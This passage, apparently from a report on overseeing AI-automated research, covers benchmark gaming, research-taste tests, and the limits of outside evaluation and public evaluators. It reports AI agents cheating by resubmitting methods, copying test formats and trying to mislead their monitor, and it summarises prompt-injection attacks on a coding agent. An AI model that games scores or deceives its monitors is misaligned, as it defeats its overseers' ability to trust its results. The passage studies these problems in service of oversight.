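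Overseers face a related problem when developers train on the tests whose results they later report. In the main experiment, improving a model on only one test did not improve it generally, so Chen and colleagues used several tests and kept another hidden. A regulator could likewise keep some tests secret from developers.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor; some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 produced a method that the paper reports as a success. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on what counted as cheating, and the agents ran on the same model, so the figure leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 didn't recognise. Chen and colleagues warn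 that an agent more intent on a high score might hide its cheating better.

### Judging which research is worth doing

An agent that proposes a bad training method soon learns this from its score, but nobody gets such quick feedback on whether a research project is worth a year's work or whether an argument about the risks of a future model is sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge which research projects are worthwhile by comparing their choices with those of safety researchers.

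Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only opinions that researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

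The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would get 55 or more right about 4% of the time, and the researchers tested several models, so even this score may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. The published percentages imply that it got only about four of the other 18 right. A proposal can answer its question closely and still describe a poor experiment, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one.

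The test treats experts' preferences as correct, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. Experts also found the task hard, and their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion and filtering. The low scores therefore show that the models don't share the experts' judgement, which is a good reason not to let models replace it, but the scores don't prove that the experts were right.

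*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why this kind of judgement matters when a company uses AI to make its next model safe. The argument doesn't depend on sabotage by the AI.

1. Safety research includes important tasks without a clear measure of success.
2. People find it hard to supervise many of these tasks.
3. Automated research may therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.
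4. The company may then be confident that its next model is safe when it isn't.

In the case Bowkis and colleagues describe, the company has a convincing safety assessment, so it has no reason to stop. If the research had simply failed to find a solution, the company would at least know that it had a problem.

The argument is weaker if researchers can make more of these tasks measurable. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, and using a few examples of a newly discovered failure to build a test for it. These methods would help with failures that someone can predict or has already seen, but less with a failure that appears only after a more capable model has worked for days, since each trial would take days instead of half an hour. Developers might then improve their models' abilities faster than their safety, because abilities are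 easier to measure.

### What outsiders can examine

A human reviewer needs access as well as judgement. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. METR had seen non-public material from Anthropic and expected the company to revise the public report (METR, 2026).

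A company's own model can't replace this kind of outside check, but the check depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company published its next risk report in August. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review but hadn't.

Some facts are almost impossible to discover from outside a company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A tester examining the public version of Claude would have found its filters working. Outsiders usually learn such things only from the company or from staff willing to talk, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff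 elsewhere more cautious.

Outside testers can also have less access to a model than it appears. Anthropic now requires them to leave on certain safeguards, which pass some requests to an older model. In one test, the security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would read. Attacks nominally on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The test is useful because it reflects what customers would experience, but 9.26% is a badly misleading measure of the new model itself. Anthropic disclosed the substitution in the system card.

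Gray Swan also found a mistake in results it had supplied for earlier system cards. Some Claude models had used extended reasoning in runs labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. Gray Swan's independence didn't prevent the mistake, and readers of those cards had no practical way to spot it.

Researchers without special access can still compare what developers publish. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula examined how transparent the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are and how far outsiders can verify them, but did not test the models (Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Researchers can use such a comparison to find that one company omits a test the others report, but not to find that a reported result is wrong.

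### Public bodies and independent evaluators

The US government has had to negotiate for some of its access. In June 2026, the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its AI for federal review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Meta was the only major American developer that hadn't agreed.

The public bodies that do this work started with very different resources. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million in 2023. In 2024, the European Commission set up its AI Office and planned to employ more than 140 people there, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These founding figures don't show what the three bodies can do today. For comparison, more than 3,000 people at Meta work mainly on privacy, according to the company's *Privacy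 Progress Update*, although many of them build products rather than check them. The AI Office's planned staff was less than a twentieth of that number.

Small public teams can share some of the work. The British and American institutes helped Gray Swan and several developers create a common benchmark for attacks that use hidden instructions. It draws on 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public competitions, which no single team could easily have written.

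The supply of private evaluators also depends on money from outside the developers. In a call for proposals, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expect of them. It offered grants of about $200,000 to $5 million for six months to two years. At $200,000 per person per year, a two-year grant of $2 million would pay for five people, before computing costs. An evaluator that takes most of its income from the developers it tests has the same conflict of interest as an auditor who depends on a client.

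Automation could help these organisations more than it helps the developers, which already have large staffs. Petri, the tool Chen and colleagues used for their simulated conversations, is open source, so a public body could run it with its own secret scenarios. It could also use a judge model from a different company, which would reduce favouritism and perhaps some shared errors. If the judge flagged 500 transcripts and each took ten minutes to read, one person could read them all in about eleven working days. That person would need enough expertise to recognise a serious failure. The developer would also need to provide the model version it uses internally as well as the one it sells.
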